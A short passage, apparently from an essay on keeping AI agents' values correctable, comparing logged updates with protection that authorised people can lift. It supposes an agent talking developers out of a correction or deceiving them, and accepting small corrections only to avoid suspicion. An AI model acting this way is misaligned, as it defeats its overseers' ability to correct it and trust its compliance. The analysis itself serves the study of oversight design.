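| Logged and reversible updates | Lost until someone notices, then restored | Training can correct it | Close monitoring and a log the agent can't alter |
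| Protection that authorised people can lift | Kept | Kept until people lift the protection | Trustworthy people and an agent that can't stop them |

A log is little help with a value that was bad from the beginning, because there is no better version to restore. Removable protection allows such a value to be corrected, but whoever can remove the protection could install bad values as easily as good ones. An agent that disliked a planned correction might also try to talk them out of it or deceive them. Developers could look for this by making small corrections from the start and checking that each one took effect, although an agent that expected larger corrections later might accept the small ones to avoid suspicion.
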